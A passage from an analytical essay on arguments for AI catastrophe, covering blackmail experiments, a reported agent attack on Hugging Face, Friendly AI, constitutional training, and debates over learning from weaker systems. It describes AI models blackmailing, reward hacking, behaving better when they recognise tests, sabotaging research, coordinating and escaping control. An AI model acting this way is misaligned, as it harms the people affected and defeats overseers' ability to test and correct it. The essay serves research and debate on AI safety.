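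The blackmail experiments are open to this criticism. Their scenario resembles a thriller, with an affair, a deadline and a single way out, and Anthropic itself says the model probably responded to it as one. Changing the AI's name in the prompt also affected the results, which supports the critics, because a settled goal of the model's own should not depend on its name. Psychologists would want many more such comparisons before attributing motives to a model.

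The usual reply is that it doesn't matter whether the model is scheming or acting a part. If it controls a real email account and sends the threat because the story seems to call for one, the executive still receives it. This is a good reply as far as safety goes, but the two explanations predict different behaviour in settings that don't resemble a story. A model that is acting a part should be harmless there, whereas one with a hidden goal might be at its most dangerous.

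The Hugging Face attack really happened, and nobody arranged the temptation on purpose, but it wasn't an experiment. Nobody has run the same agents with only solvable tasks, or without the messages, to see whether the unsolvable tasks or the messages made the difference. The investigators couldn't, because OpenAI had locked the research model away after the attack. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. METR found that these copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that the copies had misled it.

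The research on emergent misalignment and the study by Tice and colleagues are much better controlled, because both compare models that differ only in what they learned. But they measure answers to questions rather than actions with consequences, so they lack realism. No study of premise 3 yet combines a controlled comparison, a realistic situation and a leading model.

### Whether anyone can test predictions of doom

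Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, make a broader complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that AIs trained by today's methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once they are strong enough. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also predicts something about existing AIs, rather than for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, and they say the book has no such theory.

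Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence in an online appendix, including blackmail by Claude and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that none of this is alien, since Hitler was a person and blackmail is a human crime. They add that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

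This effectively answers the claim that AI is alien, but premise 3 doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only that the first superintelligence's aims may conflict with people's, and people's aims often conflict with each other. Few people would give control of the world to someone chosen at random, and even fewer would give it to a blackmailer. If models resemble people, how safe they are depends largely on which people they resemble.

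Barnett and colleagues argue more convincingly against the analogy between training and evolution, which pessimists illustrate with contraception. Evolution can change only the genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like an upbringing, which is fairly predictable. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. This difference does weaken the analogy, but it doesn't restore confidence in training, because a developer who can adjust every connection still doesn't know which adjustments make a model kind and which make it good at appearing kind. For example, researchers who trained GPT-4o to write insecure code unintentionally gave it opinions about enslaving people.

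Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as evidence but dismiss good behaviour because companies train models to seem friendly. By that reasoning, they write, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. Millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting. A reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum protested that they accept only one kind of evidence. But an argument can establish only that a disaster is possible, and pessimists, like everyone else, need observations to estimate how probable it is.

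A small calculation shows how far each side is right. Suppose that a model with good values would behave well in 99 per cent of tests, and a model with bad values in 95 per cent, because it has learned to seem friendly. One failure multiplies the odds that the model is bad by

0.05 / 0.01 = 5,

while one success multiplies them by only

0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 0.96.

Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore give a single failure much more weight than a single success. But a hundred independent successes together reduce the odds that the model is bad by a factor of about 60, and Barnett's criticism of a theory that left them out would be fair.

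The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a model with bad values behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity, it will pass every test for the same reason, and a hundred successes are hardly better evidence than one. People can't distinguish such a model from a kind one by its ordinary good behaviour. The July attack doesn't settle the matter either, because both sides expected AIs to cheat. Barnett and colleagues had already named this sort of cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, as one of the most plausible risks of future AI. The two sides disagree about what AIs will do when they are too strong for people to stop.

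## Giving the first AI the right values

Optimists usually answer that developers can make premise 3 false by choosing an AI's goals well, though it may end up with harmful goals if nobody does. Yudkowsky worked out the first detailed version of this answer two decades before there were capable language models to test it on.

### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" for an AI that makes plans in the real world and benefits people without harming them. The word describes the AI's behaviour, not a particular mechanism inside it. Because he expected such an AI to improve itself far beyond human level, he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is less clever than its makers or believes something false.

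This rules out the safeguards most people think of first, including Asimov's Three Laws. A self-improving AI can rewrite any part of itself, so sooner or later it will examine every rule its programmers put in and decide whether to keep it. Suppose they add code that makes it believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras show. A simple AI will go on believing this, but one that can ask where its beliefs come from will notice that it has no evidence for this one and remove the code. Yudkowsky thought an AI would also remove a rule against harming people if it had no reason of its own to want that rule.

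He contrasted such rules with a fast method for sorting a list. If someone deletes the method, an AI that wants to think quickly will invent it again. A safeguard would last just as well if the AI already cared about what the safeguard protects. Programmers who rely on imposed rules need more rules to stop the AI from removing the first ones, and they have to fear every increase in its intelligence.

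Yudkowsky wanted safeguards and thought a good AI would agree to them. A young AI that cares about people knows that its code may contain mistakes, so it has reason to help its programmers find them. He proposed a "flight recorder", which would copy the AI's thoughts in readable form to storage that it couldn't alter. He also proposed a rule against ever hiding anything from the programmers. Hiding something might occasionally help people, but an AI that believes it is in such a case has more likely gone wrong. It can work this out in advance, so it should want a safeguard that would stop it whether or not it was right.

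The argument works for an AI that has good goals and slightly doubts them, but it gives no protection against an AI whose goals were bad from the start. Yudkowsky made the same point himself, saying that if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost".

### Why good goals might last

People often ask why an AI that can change its own goals wouldn't do so. Yudkowsky and colleagues answer with an example about Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill anyone. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to, because he can foresee that people would die. Similarly, an AI would judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now, so an AI that cared about people would refuse to stop caring.

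Omohundro and Bostrom thought this same tendency to preserve goals would make a badly designed AI dangerous. It protects bad goals as well as good ones, so Minsky's theorem-proving machine would refuse a pill that made it care about people. If Ward and Semler are right that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, a hostile AI might be easier to correct than pessimists fear, but a friendly AI's goals might also change.

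In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a chain of AIs in which each builds the next. If people give the first AI the right values, including a desire for its successors to share them, it will try to build a benevolent successor, which will try to build another. People would then have to get only the first AI right. Chalmers did not think this guaranteed a good result, since the values might still change along the chain.

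A small error at each step can add up. If each generation passes on its values intact with probability 0.99, the probability that they survive 100 generations is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If the AIs catch and repair nine errors in ten, the chance of a lasting error falls to 0.1 per cent per generation, and the probability of survival rises to

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90.

These figures are illustrative, and they assume that errors are independent, equally likely in every generation and permanent unless repaired. Independence is particularly doubtful for the repairs, because the AI that checks a successor's values may be the one that built it, and a gap in its understanding could both cause an error and hide it. If half of the errors are invisible to the checkers, and they catch nine in ten of the others, the values have only about a 58 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations.

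The chain could also be safer than the simple calculation implies, because a more intelligent AI might be better at copying its values. If the risk of an error starts at 1 per cent and halves with every generation, the total risk stays below 2 per cent, however long the chain is.

| Assumption about errors | Chance that the values survive 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 1% per generation, no repairs | 37% |
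| 1% per generation, half invisible to the checkers, nine in ten of the rest repaired | 58% |
| 1% per generation, nine in ten repaired | 90% |
| 1% at first, halving each generation, no repairs | 98% |

Yudkowsky expected something like the last row, because he thought every gain in intelligence would strengthen the Friendliness of an AI that already wanted to be Friendly. But a more intelligent successor may have new concepts that its predecessor's values don't cover, and then even an AI that copies values perfectly would have to decide what the old values imply.

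A "generation" could also be as small as one change to an AI's code. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI making a million such changes in sequence. For a 90 per cent chance that none is catastrophic, each change could have only about a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe. Ordinary testing could hardly establish odds that low, so they hoped for something closer to mathematical proof of what a Friendly AI was trying to do. In their example, nobody can prove that the chess computer Deep Blue will beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspector may be able to confirm that it searches for winning positions. Their hope was reasonable for a program that people write line by line, but not for a language model, because nobody can yet reliably read its goals from its internal workings.

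### Happiness and smiling faces

An AI's goal has to be good as well as lasting. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed human happiness as the goal. He wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, rewarding them for human happiness and penalising them for unhappiness. Yudkowsky quotes the proposal in his essay *Magical Categories* and notes that it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

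In an exchange that Hibbard (2003) quotes, Yudkowsky objected that a drug would satisfy this goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". By 2008 his example had changed from mannequins to microscopic smiley faces covering the galaxy. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* reproduces the 2008 passage, in which the AI seems to work well at first because, while it is weak, it can get its reward only by making real people smile. Once it is powerful enough, it can get the reward by manufacturing smiles instead.

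In his indignant *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard wrote that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face, and that Yudkowsky cared more about dramatic effect than truth. He also thought that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions far more accurately.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI would see the difference but might have no reason to count only the human face as an example of happiness. He cited a well-known, possibly apocryphal story about a neural network meant to detect tanks in army photographs. All the tanks in its examples had been photographed on cloudy days, so it learned to detect clouds. A network the size of a planet could have made the same mistake, because detecting clouds fitted the examples as well as detecting tanks did. A smile on a badly burned face also differs from the usual examples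 but should count, and examples of ordinary smiles don't show why it should count when a mannequin's shouldn't.

Hibbard kept refining the idea. By 2006 his superintelligence would also model what makes each person happy in the long term and give more weight to unhappiness, so that it concentrated on people who were suffering. A critic answered that it could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. In a 2012 paper on "model-based utility functions", Hibbard accepted that an AI which values its own observations might deceive itself by tampering with them, and he proposed defining its goal in terms of its model of the world instead. He thereby conceded an important part of Yudkowsky's case, that a goal can be satisfied by evidence of a good result without the result itself, but not that the AI would fill the galaxy with smiley faces.

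The smiley faces now look like a poor prediction. Today's language models learn about happiness from an enormous amount of writing, and any of them can explain why a mannequin isn't happy. But developers still train models partly on human approval. Approval is evidence that an answer is good, just as a smile is evidence of happiness, but a model can also win approval by flattering people.

### What people would want if they knew more

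Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to pick a single goal such as happiness. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his theory of what a Friendly AI should aim for. The AI would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were" (quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). It would do this for humanity as a whole and act on the desires that converge.

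LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. If you hand him box A, you follow his decision without giving him what he wanted. An AI that followed whole societies' instructions in this way could do great harm when those instructions were based on mistakes. Moral beliefs also change. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

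Fred is an easy case because he has one clear desire and one false belief. A man who wants to finish his novel but spends every day on the internet is harder to help. An AI could block most of the internet for him, or it could write the novel itself. To choose, it has to decide which of his desires matter most, and he might not know the answer even if he knew everything else. Different people's desires might also not converge. The proposal describes what the AI should want without explaining how to make it want that.

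The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* goes further and argues that no design could guarantee moral behaviour. It imagines a robot babysitter looking after a boy who asks for ice cream. The robot has to consider the child's health and mood, whether he has had dinner, what his parents would say, and how much force it may use if he takes the ice cream without asking. These considerations conflict, and more computing power wouldn't settle how to weigh them. The essay concludes that programmers would have to solve all of ethics before they could promise a moral machine.

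Yudkowsky answered in 2001 that programmers need much less than that to have a target. If 95 per cent of people think it would be bad for an AI to wipe out humanity, the programmers know at least one thing they have to prevent. This is a good answer about disaster, since babysitters keep children alive without a complete theory of ethics. It is less reassuring about everything short of disaster, because a superintelligence that fulfilled premise 2 would settle disputed moral questions for everybody, and people who disagreed would have no way to appeal.

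### Who writes the values

Hibbard also had a political objection. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he complained that Yudkowsky's institute left words such as "good" and "mistaken" for programmers or the AI itself to define. He predicted that companies and governments would own the most powerful AIs and define these words to suit themselves. Companies would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation on them.

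Yudkowsky (2003) admitted in his reply that the theory was incomplete, but denied that there was anything to fight over. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could just as easily give it values that represented the whole species. He was afraid of people who would get the definitions wrong and build an AI that didn't do what they expected. He doubted that anybody with the deep understanding needed to succeed would use it for something as "small and mean" as profit or power.

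Later events have contradicted him on that last point. Companies now influence their models' values without any deep theory of morality, so people seem able to shape an AI's values without much wisdom about what those values should be. He could reply that this influence is too shallow to survive in a superintelligence. But if it did survive, Hibbard's question about who chooses the values would become urgent.

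One of the main methods is to train a model using a written constitution. Anthropic's researchers introduced this method in 2022 as "constitutional AI". A model answers a request, checks its answer against a written principle, criticises it and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and those choices are used as the reward in further training. People write the principles, but an AI applies them in far more cases than people could check.

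The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies mostly on explanation and judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. It is closer to Friendly AI than to the Three Laws in that it tries to give the model reasons it might accept as its own. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with examples that included the assistant's reasoning suggest that giving reasons helps. Still, the constitution only describes the values Anthropic hopes for. Training has to instil them, and a model could learn to quote the document without caring about anything in it. The document was also written by a company, as Hibbard would have predicted.

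### Goertzel's demand for an argument

Some critics have doubted that any of this effort is necessary. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had once praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the institute's view of the danger and had to construct one himself. In his version, an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably improve itself very quickly. It will then probably become one of the vast majority of possible minds whose values don't fit human ones well enough to keep people happy or even alive. He thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept them.

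One reader replied that society already has institutions that pursue the wrong goals, such as political parties that put campaign funds ahead of the issues. He asked how people could control something much more intelligent if they can't correct these. The comparison shows that goals go wrong easily, but parties and companies depend on people to do their work, which limits the damage.

Another reader thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would have to develop empathy, because cooperating with people would benefit it more in the long run than destroying them. The economic theory of comparative advantage seems to support this. It says that trading with somebody who is worse than you at everything can still be worthwhile, because you can't do everything at once. But this only shows that trading with people can be better than leaving them alone. Others pointed out that a superintelligence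 might be able to take the materials that people use, or are made of, and turn them into something more productive than a trading partner, so its self-interest would be a poor substitute for good values.

Goertzel's complaint was reasonable in 2010, and Bostrom later supplied much of the missing argument in his book. Like the comparison with purple whales, the version Goertzel reconstructed is weak because developers don't pick a mind at random. Nobody has a provably Friendly design yet, so the practical question is whether something less than proof could be good enough.

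### Karnofsky's objection to a single bet

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that even an apparent proof that an AI had the right goals would not be enough. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces his thought experiment. The Singularity Institute builds a superintelligence and has a formal argument that its goals are Friendly. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument and find no mistake. Karnofsky put the probability of a bad outcome at more than 90 per cent if the institute then switched the machine on.

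He listed several things that might have gone wrong. The proof might contain an error, or its formal definition of safety might not match what the programmers meant. Even if the definition matched, their values might be catastrophic in a way nobody foresaw. The AI might also have a flawed picture of the world that causes trouble only after it has changed its surroundings. Cryptographers still make the first two kinds of mistake after decades of proving their systems secure.

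Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure, and it is high. If these four dangers were independent and equally serious, a 10 per cent chance of avoiding them all would mean that the institute had only about a 56 per cent chance of avoiding each one (0.56^4 ≈ 0.10). That is pessimistic about a proof that a hundred experts have checked. However, he also expected dangers that he hadn't thought of, and a list of known risks can't show how many of those there are.

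A reader answered that an attempt at Friendliness might fail, but that not trying would almost certainly produce an unfriendly AI. This is a good reason to work on the problem, but it doesn't justify switching on the AI, which is what Karnofsky objected to. Another reader worried that a near miss might be worse than extinction, because an AI that got one important value backwards might keep people alive in terrible conditions. A third suggested building less powerful AIs first, which could help check the proofs.

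Karnofsky's main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. This is a strong objection to working out a theory of Friendliness and then risking the world on its being right. It is weaker against today's methods, because developers train a model, observe what it does and train it again. This gives them plenty of feedback, provided they can tell good behaviour from bad.

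### Whether success will carry over to stronger systems

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks that developers can still tell whether a model has the right values, but that this will change. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that most current language models are pretty well aligned, and that he would probably choose the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus over that of an average person. But he thinks the problem as a whole may still be as hard as the Apollo programme, because people can now judge a model by reading a transcript of what it did, and they couldn't do that with a system whose actions are too complicated for them to understand.

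At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of a catastrophic problem from each of three sources. He gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that learning to predict text would by itself produce a model with dangerous goals, and has since lowered this to 1 to 5 per cent. He gave a 10 to 15 per cent chance that further training would bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate. His highest estimate, 20 to 25 per cent, was for training on long tasks in the real world. Hubinger is very positive about current models, but if the three risks were independent, his latest figure for the first and his 2024 figures for the others would give a total risk of about 29 to 39 per cent.

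He worries that a stronger model can play different characters. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training favours simpler characters, such as the melodramatic AIs of fiction. A strong model could convincingly act as it predicts a real superintelligence would. If that character were misaligned, it would hide this much better than a character who writes out his plans for blackmail.

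Training an AI on long tasks could create a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose developers train an AI to run a company and reward it for profits over several years. This would reward it for gathering money and influence, and it might develop long-term goals of its own. If it then behaved well in training to protect those goals, it would already earn the full reward, so training would no longer push those goals to change.

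When Hubinger wrote this in late 2025, he thought developers had done too little training of this kind to encounter the problem. The attack on Hugging Face came several months later. The agents pursued access over several days, but they wrote down what they were doing, so the attack belongs with the cases he considers easy to detect.

Hubinger sees some hope for the harder ones. A more capable model may get better at acting well when it knows it is being watched, but not necessarily at keeping that knowledge out of its thoughts, where researchers might learn to find it. He also proposes a way to strengthen a model's good character. In one experiment, researchers used artificial documents to teach a model about a character that exploits flaws in the system that scores its answers. When they then trained the model to show some of this character's habits, the others appeared without training.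 Hubinger suggests that developers do the same with a good character by describing all its virtues, training the ones that are easy to check and hoping that the rest follow. The method is promising, but developers would rely on it most for the virtues they can't check.

### Letting AI do the research

Many researchers hope that AI itself will solve the rest of the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for this in a 2025 essay. He is most frightened of a situation where fast AI labour improves AI's abilities while safety still depends on people, who are slow and few. His goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build this AI first and use it to speed up the remaining work.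 Even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they might be able to with this AI's help.

The plan depends on whether people can recognise good research by an AI. Carlsmith is optimistic about experimental work, because scientists have a good record of judging experiments. For example, if an AI claims to have found a way to make models lie less, researchers can try it and count the lies. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as an argument that a certain kind of training will remain safe in a superintelligence. Researchers can't test that argument in advance, and human experts already disagree about which existing conceptual work is good. They can usually assume that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they have less reason to assume this about an AI, which may have learned to produce work that merely looks convincing.

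Carlsmith proposes starting with the experimental work and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest. This is sensible, but it could still fail if the AI sabotages its research or deliberately underperforms, or if nobody spends enough time or money on the work. He says he has no fancy response to these practical problems, and that developers may have to hold back the growth of AI's abilities to make time for the work.

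Hubinger supports the plan too, but thinks people still have to work on the hard problems themselves. Someone has to align the automated researcher before trusting it, and people who have never worked on a problem will struggle to judge an AI's solution. The researcher would in effect be an early link in Chalmers's chain, because its work would shape the values of later systems. Its usefulness as a checker would therefore depend on whether it could see mistakes it was inclined to make itself. METR's investigators had a similar problem when they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts.

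## Learning from weaker systems first

Premise 4 is that people could not correct the first superintelligence if its aims turned out to conflict with theirs. Many developers reply that they don't have to succeed at the first attempt, because they are building weaker AIs first. People can survive and study the failures of these AIs, so developers expect to have fixed most of what makes AIs go wrong by the time one is dangerous. This reply extends Asimov's argument about knife handles to a series of increasingly powerful AIs.

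Practice on weak AIs can make a disaster with a strong one less likely, because developers who have corrected many bad AIs should be better at building a good one, but it can't make that disaster reversible. In the notation for the four premises, it lowers *p*₃ but doesn't change *p*₄. The response therefore works only if the lessons still apply to an AI that nobody could correct.

### The first critical try

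Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time an AI is in a position to take over, because nobody could try again after a failure. Carlsmith has examined what this phrase adds to the fact that some mistakes are fatal. Drinking from a bottle of water is also a critical try, since someone who drinks deadly poison by mistake can't learn from it, but nobody worries because the water is almost certainly fine. People also sometimes succeed at very hard things the first time, as with the Moon landing, by rehearsing in similar enough but less dangerous conditions.

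Carlsmith concludes that the worry has to be more specific, namely that rehearsals may not teach people enough about an AI's motives, for instance because the AI is working against their attempts to find out. He adds that developers may not know when the critical try is happening, and that surviving it wouldn't end the danger, because somebody might then build an even stronger AI.

The phrase also suggests a single machine, but Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage that AIs might have over people.

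| Kind of advantage | How people could lose control | Whether Carlsmith thinks people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough, and he thinks people should aim for this |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over together, and are able to coordinate | Harder, but people could stop AIs from communicating or rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs |
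| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power at about the same time without coordinating | Hardest, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a long period without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with each AI |

Preventing any one AI from having a unilateral advantage may give AIs a coordination advantage. For example, people would probably need superintelligent defenders to stop a superintelligent hacker, and the hacker and defenders might then be able to overpower everyone else if they worked together. Carlsmith sees some ways to avoid this, such as using defensive tools that have no goals and whose workings people can check. He also thinks keeping AIs from coordinating could be an important defence while they are only somewhat superhuman. The attack on Hugging Face is discouraging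 because OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents coordinated even though they were far weaker than the AIs Carlsmith has in mind.

AIs that never communicate could still overwhelm people by failing at the same time. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from its developer and copying itself onto servers in one country, while another, perhaps unaware of the first, does the same elsewhere. People may be able to deal with the first escape before the second begins if the two are six months apart, but perhaps not if they are days apart. A war or a natural disaster could give many AIs an opportunity at once, and one AI's visible attempt could encourage others to join in.

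The Frankenstein objection usually concerns one AI gaining a unilateral advantage. Even if people prevent that, premise 4 could be true of AIs as a group while being false of each AI individually. Learning from failure is most likely to work against long-term correlation, because people would see each escape as it happened and survive the early ones. It is least likely to work against a single AI that fails only once.

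### Barak and Yudkowsky on the gap between before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. The book compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes them richer, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is.

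In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Boaz Barak (2025) finds this picture too binary. Barak works on AI safety at OpenAI and accepts that AI could end in catastrophe. He points out that AI's abilities have so far grown continuously, though very quickly, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. He therefore expects no single moment at which AI becomes superhuman, and he expects people to have better AI to help with defence and safety research at every stage. If AIs were developing a tendency to pursue their own goals in secret, he thinks people would see failures of increasing size long before one that killed everyone. He also complains that the book describes accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft without mentioning the reactors and spacecraft that worked.

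Yudkowsky replied under Barak's post that he meant the gap between failures people can observe and learn from and a failure that kills the observer. He wrote, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." There is a first AI that could succeed in taking over, however many steps lead up to it, and what people know about alignment by then comes from AIs that could not.

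The book's online supplement illustrates this with a co-worker called Bob. You are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He behaves well, but you learn little from this, because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. As the real dictator, he would command the army and have options he lacked during the test.

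Barak answered that AI would not jump from the mock job to the real one. Many Bobs would start as interns and become junior employees, managers of other Bobs, and perhaps the real mayor of a town and the governor of a province. For the story to end in an unexpected disaster, all of them would have to seem perfectly helpful until the last promotion. They would have to hide their intentions perfectly while they were still imperfect at everything else, which he finds highly unlikely.

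This is a good objection to a story with no warnings, but another participant in the discussion described how the warnings might stop too early. Suppose AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, but a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. People can then study only the AIs too weak to hide, and these may be unlike the rest precisely because they were caught. If developers try a remedy on an AI near the lower level and the bad behaviour disappears, they can't tell whether the remedy made the AI honest or slightly better at hiding.

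A gradual increase in ability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose that an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and that it will try once the chance reaches 23 per cent. For 22 days it looks harmless, and on the next day it acts. Barak objected to such examples that there would be many AIs from several companies, and some would reveal their intentions early. His objection is plausible if the AIs have different thresholds. If ten AIs had thresholds scattered at random between 0 and 100 per cent, the lowest would on average be about 9 per cent. The AI with that threshold would probably fail, and people would learn from the attempt. But ten copies of one model might all have the same threshold, and then none of them would give an early warning.

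Another participant in the discussion made a simpler argument against Yudkowsky: a new setting doesn't by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Pessimists have to show why things are likely to break when AI becomes able to overpower people. Their reason is that an AI with bad goals gains by betraying people only when it can succeed. But this applies only to an AI that has bad goals and is biding its time, and Barak expects developers to detect that tendency while it is still weak.

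The attack on Hugging Face fits his prediction fairly well. It was a large and visible failure by AIs that were far from able to take over the world. It can't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky also expects failures that people survive but doubts that fixing them will be enough.

### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk, argues that they need an assumption they hardly defend. They write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Collier says this implicitly assumes that today's AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them can teach people nothing. A sudden jump from subhuman to superhuman ability would explain such a difference, but Yudkowsky and Soares give the idea only two sentences, in the book's introduction. She thinks people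 will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

She also thinks events so far count against a jump. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and they have spent years there. He replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, which did not convince her. Jakub Kraus (2025) makes a similar complaint in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, where he finds no explanation of why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs strong enough to be a point of no return. Kraus guesses that the idea comes from the way human intelligence shot past that of chimpanzees once human brains had grown several times larger. He thinks a similar break in AI is far from certain, and that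 without one, using each generation of AI to make the next one safer could keep working.

A rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Everything people have learned from earlier spacecraft is relevant, but they have only one chance to deflect the asteroid because missing would be fatal. Similarly, gradual progress would let developers practise on related problems that are probably easier. An AI that tried to take over and failed might teach them something useful, but it would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. The rebuttal adds that the book's takeover story deliberately uses an AI that can't improve itself much until people have already lost.

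The rebuttal is right that "one shot" doesn't depend on a sudden jump, since gradual progress can still end in an irreversible mistake. But Collier is right about the book's confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think failure is almost certain, which requires that practice help very little, and a sudden jump would be the clearest reason for that. Without one, they have to rely on other reasons, such as AIs deceiving the people who study them. The asteroid comparison also makes practice look more useful than it may be, because an asteroid obeys the same physics in a rehearsal as in the real attempt, while an AI might behave differently when someone is watching.

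Continuous progress can also be too fast to learn from. Suppose developers need six months to understand a failure and repair its cause, and capability doubles every four months. By the time the repair is ready, the newest AI is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the one that failed. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. Progress is equally smooth in both cases, but in the second, the lessons from the failure have to apply across a much larger gap in capability.

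### What a clean test record proves

Before developers can repair a failure, they have to find it, and they mostly do so by testing. If an AI fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the failure rate *p* is about 0.3 per cent, the probability of passing all 1,000 tests is 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. If a system passes all 1,000 tests, we can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

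A model with that record that carries out a million tasks a day could still fail almost 3,000 times a day. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, developers would need about three million tests without a failure. They can run that many for short conversations, but hardly for projects that take an agent several days.

The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves in use as it does in tests. Suppose it can recognise some of the tests, always behaves well in those, and never mistakes a real task for a test. Then only the tests it failed to recognise are evidence of how it will behave in use.

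| Share of tests the AI recognises | What 1,000 clean tests show about its failure rate in real use |
|---|---|
| None | Below 0.3% |
| Half | Below 0.6% |
| 90% | Below 3% |
| 99% | Below 30% |
| All | Nothing |

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, and people about 92 per cent. Today's models are much stronger, so Gemini's figure is more likely to understate their ability than to overstate it.

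Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, as at least one experiment has shown. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against people's wishes, and its rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the researchers also found that models behaved better when they believed they were being tested, so the training probably achieved less than these figures suggest. One of Barak's co-authors on the paper warned, in the discussion of Barak's post, that as models become more aware of their situation and receive more safety training, observed misbehaviour will tend to fall to zero, which will look like progress.

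However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and still broke into another company's systems. So a model that knows it is in a test may still misbehave openly if it misunderstands what the test measures.

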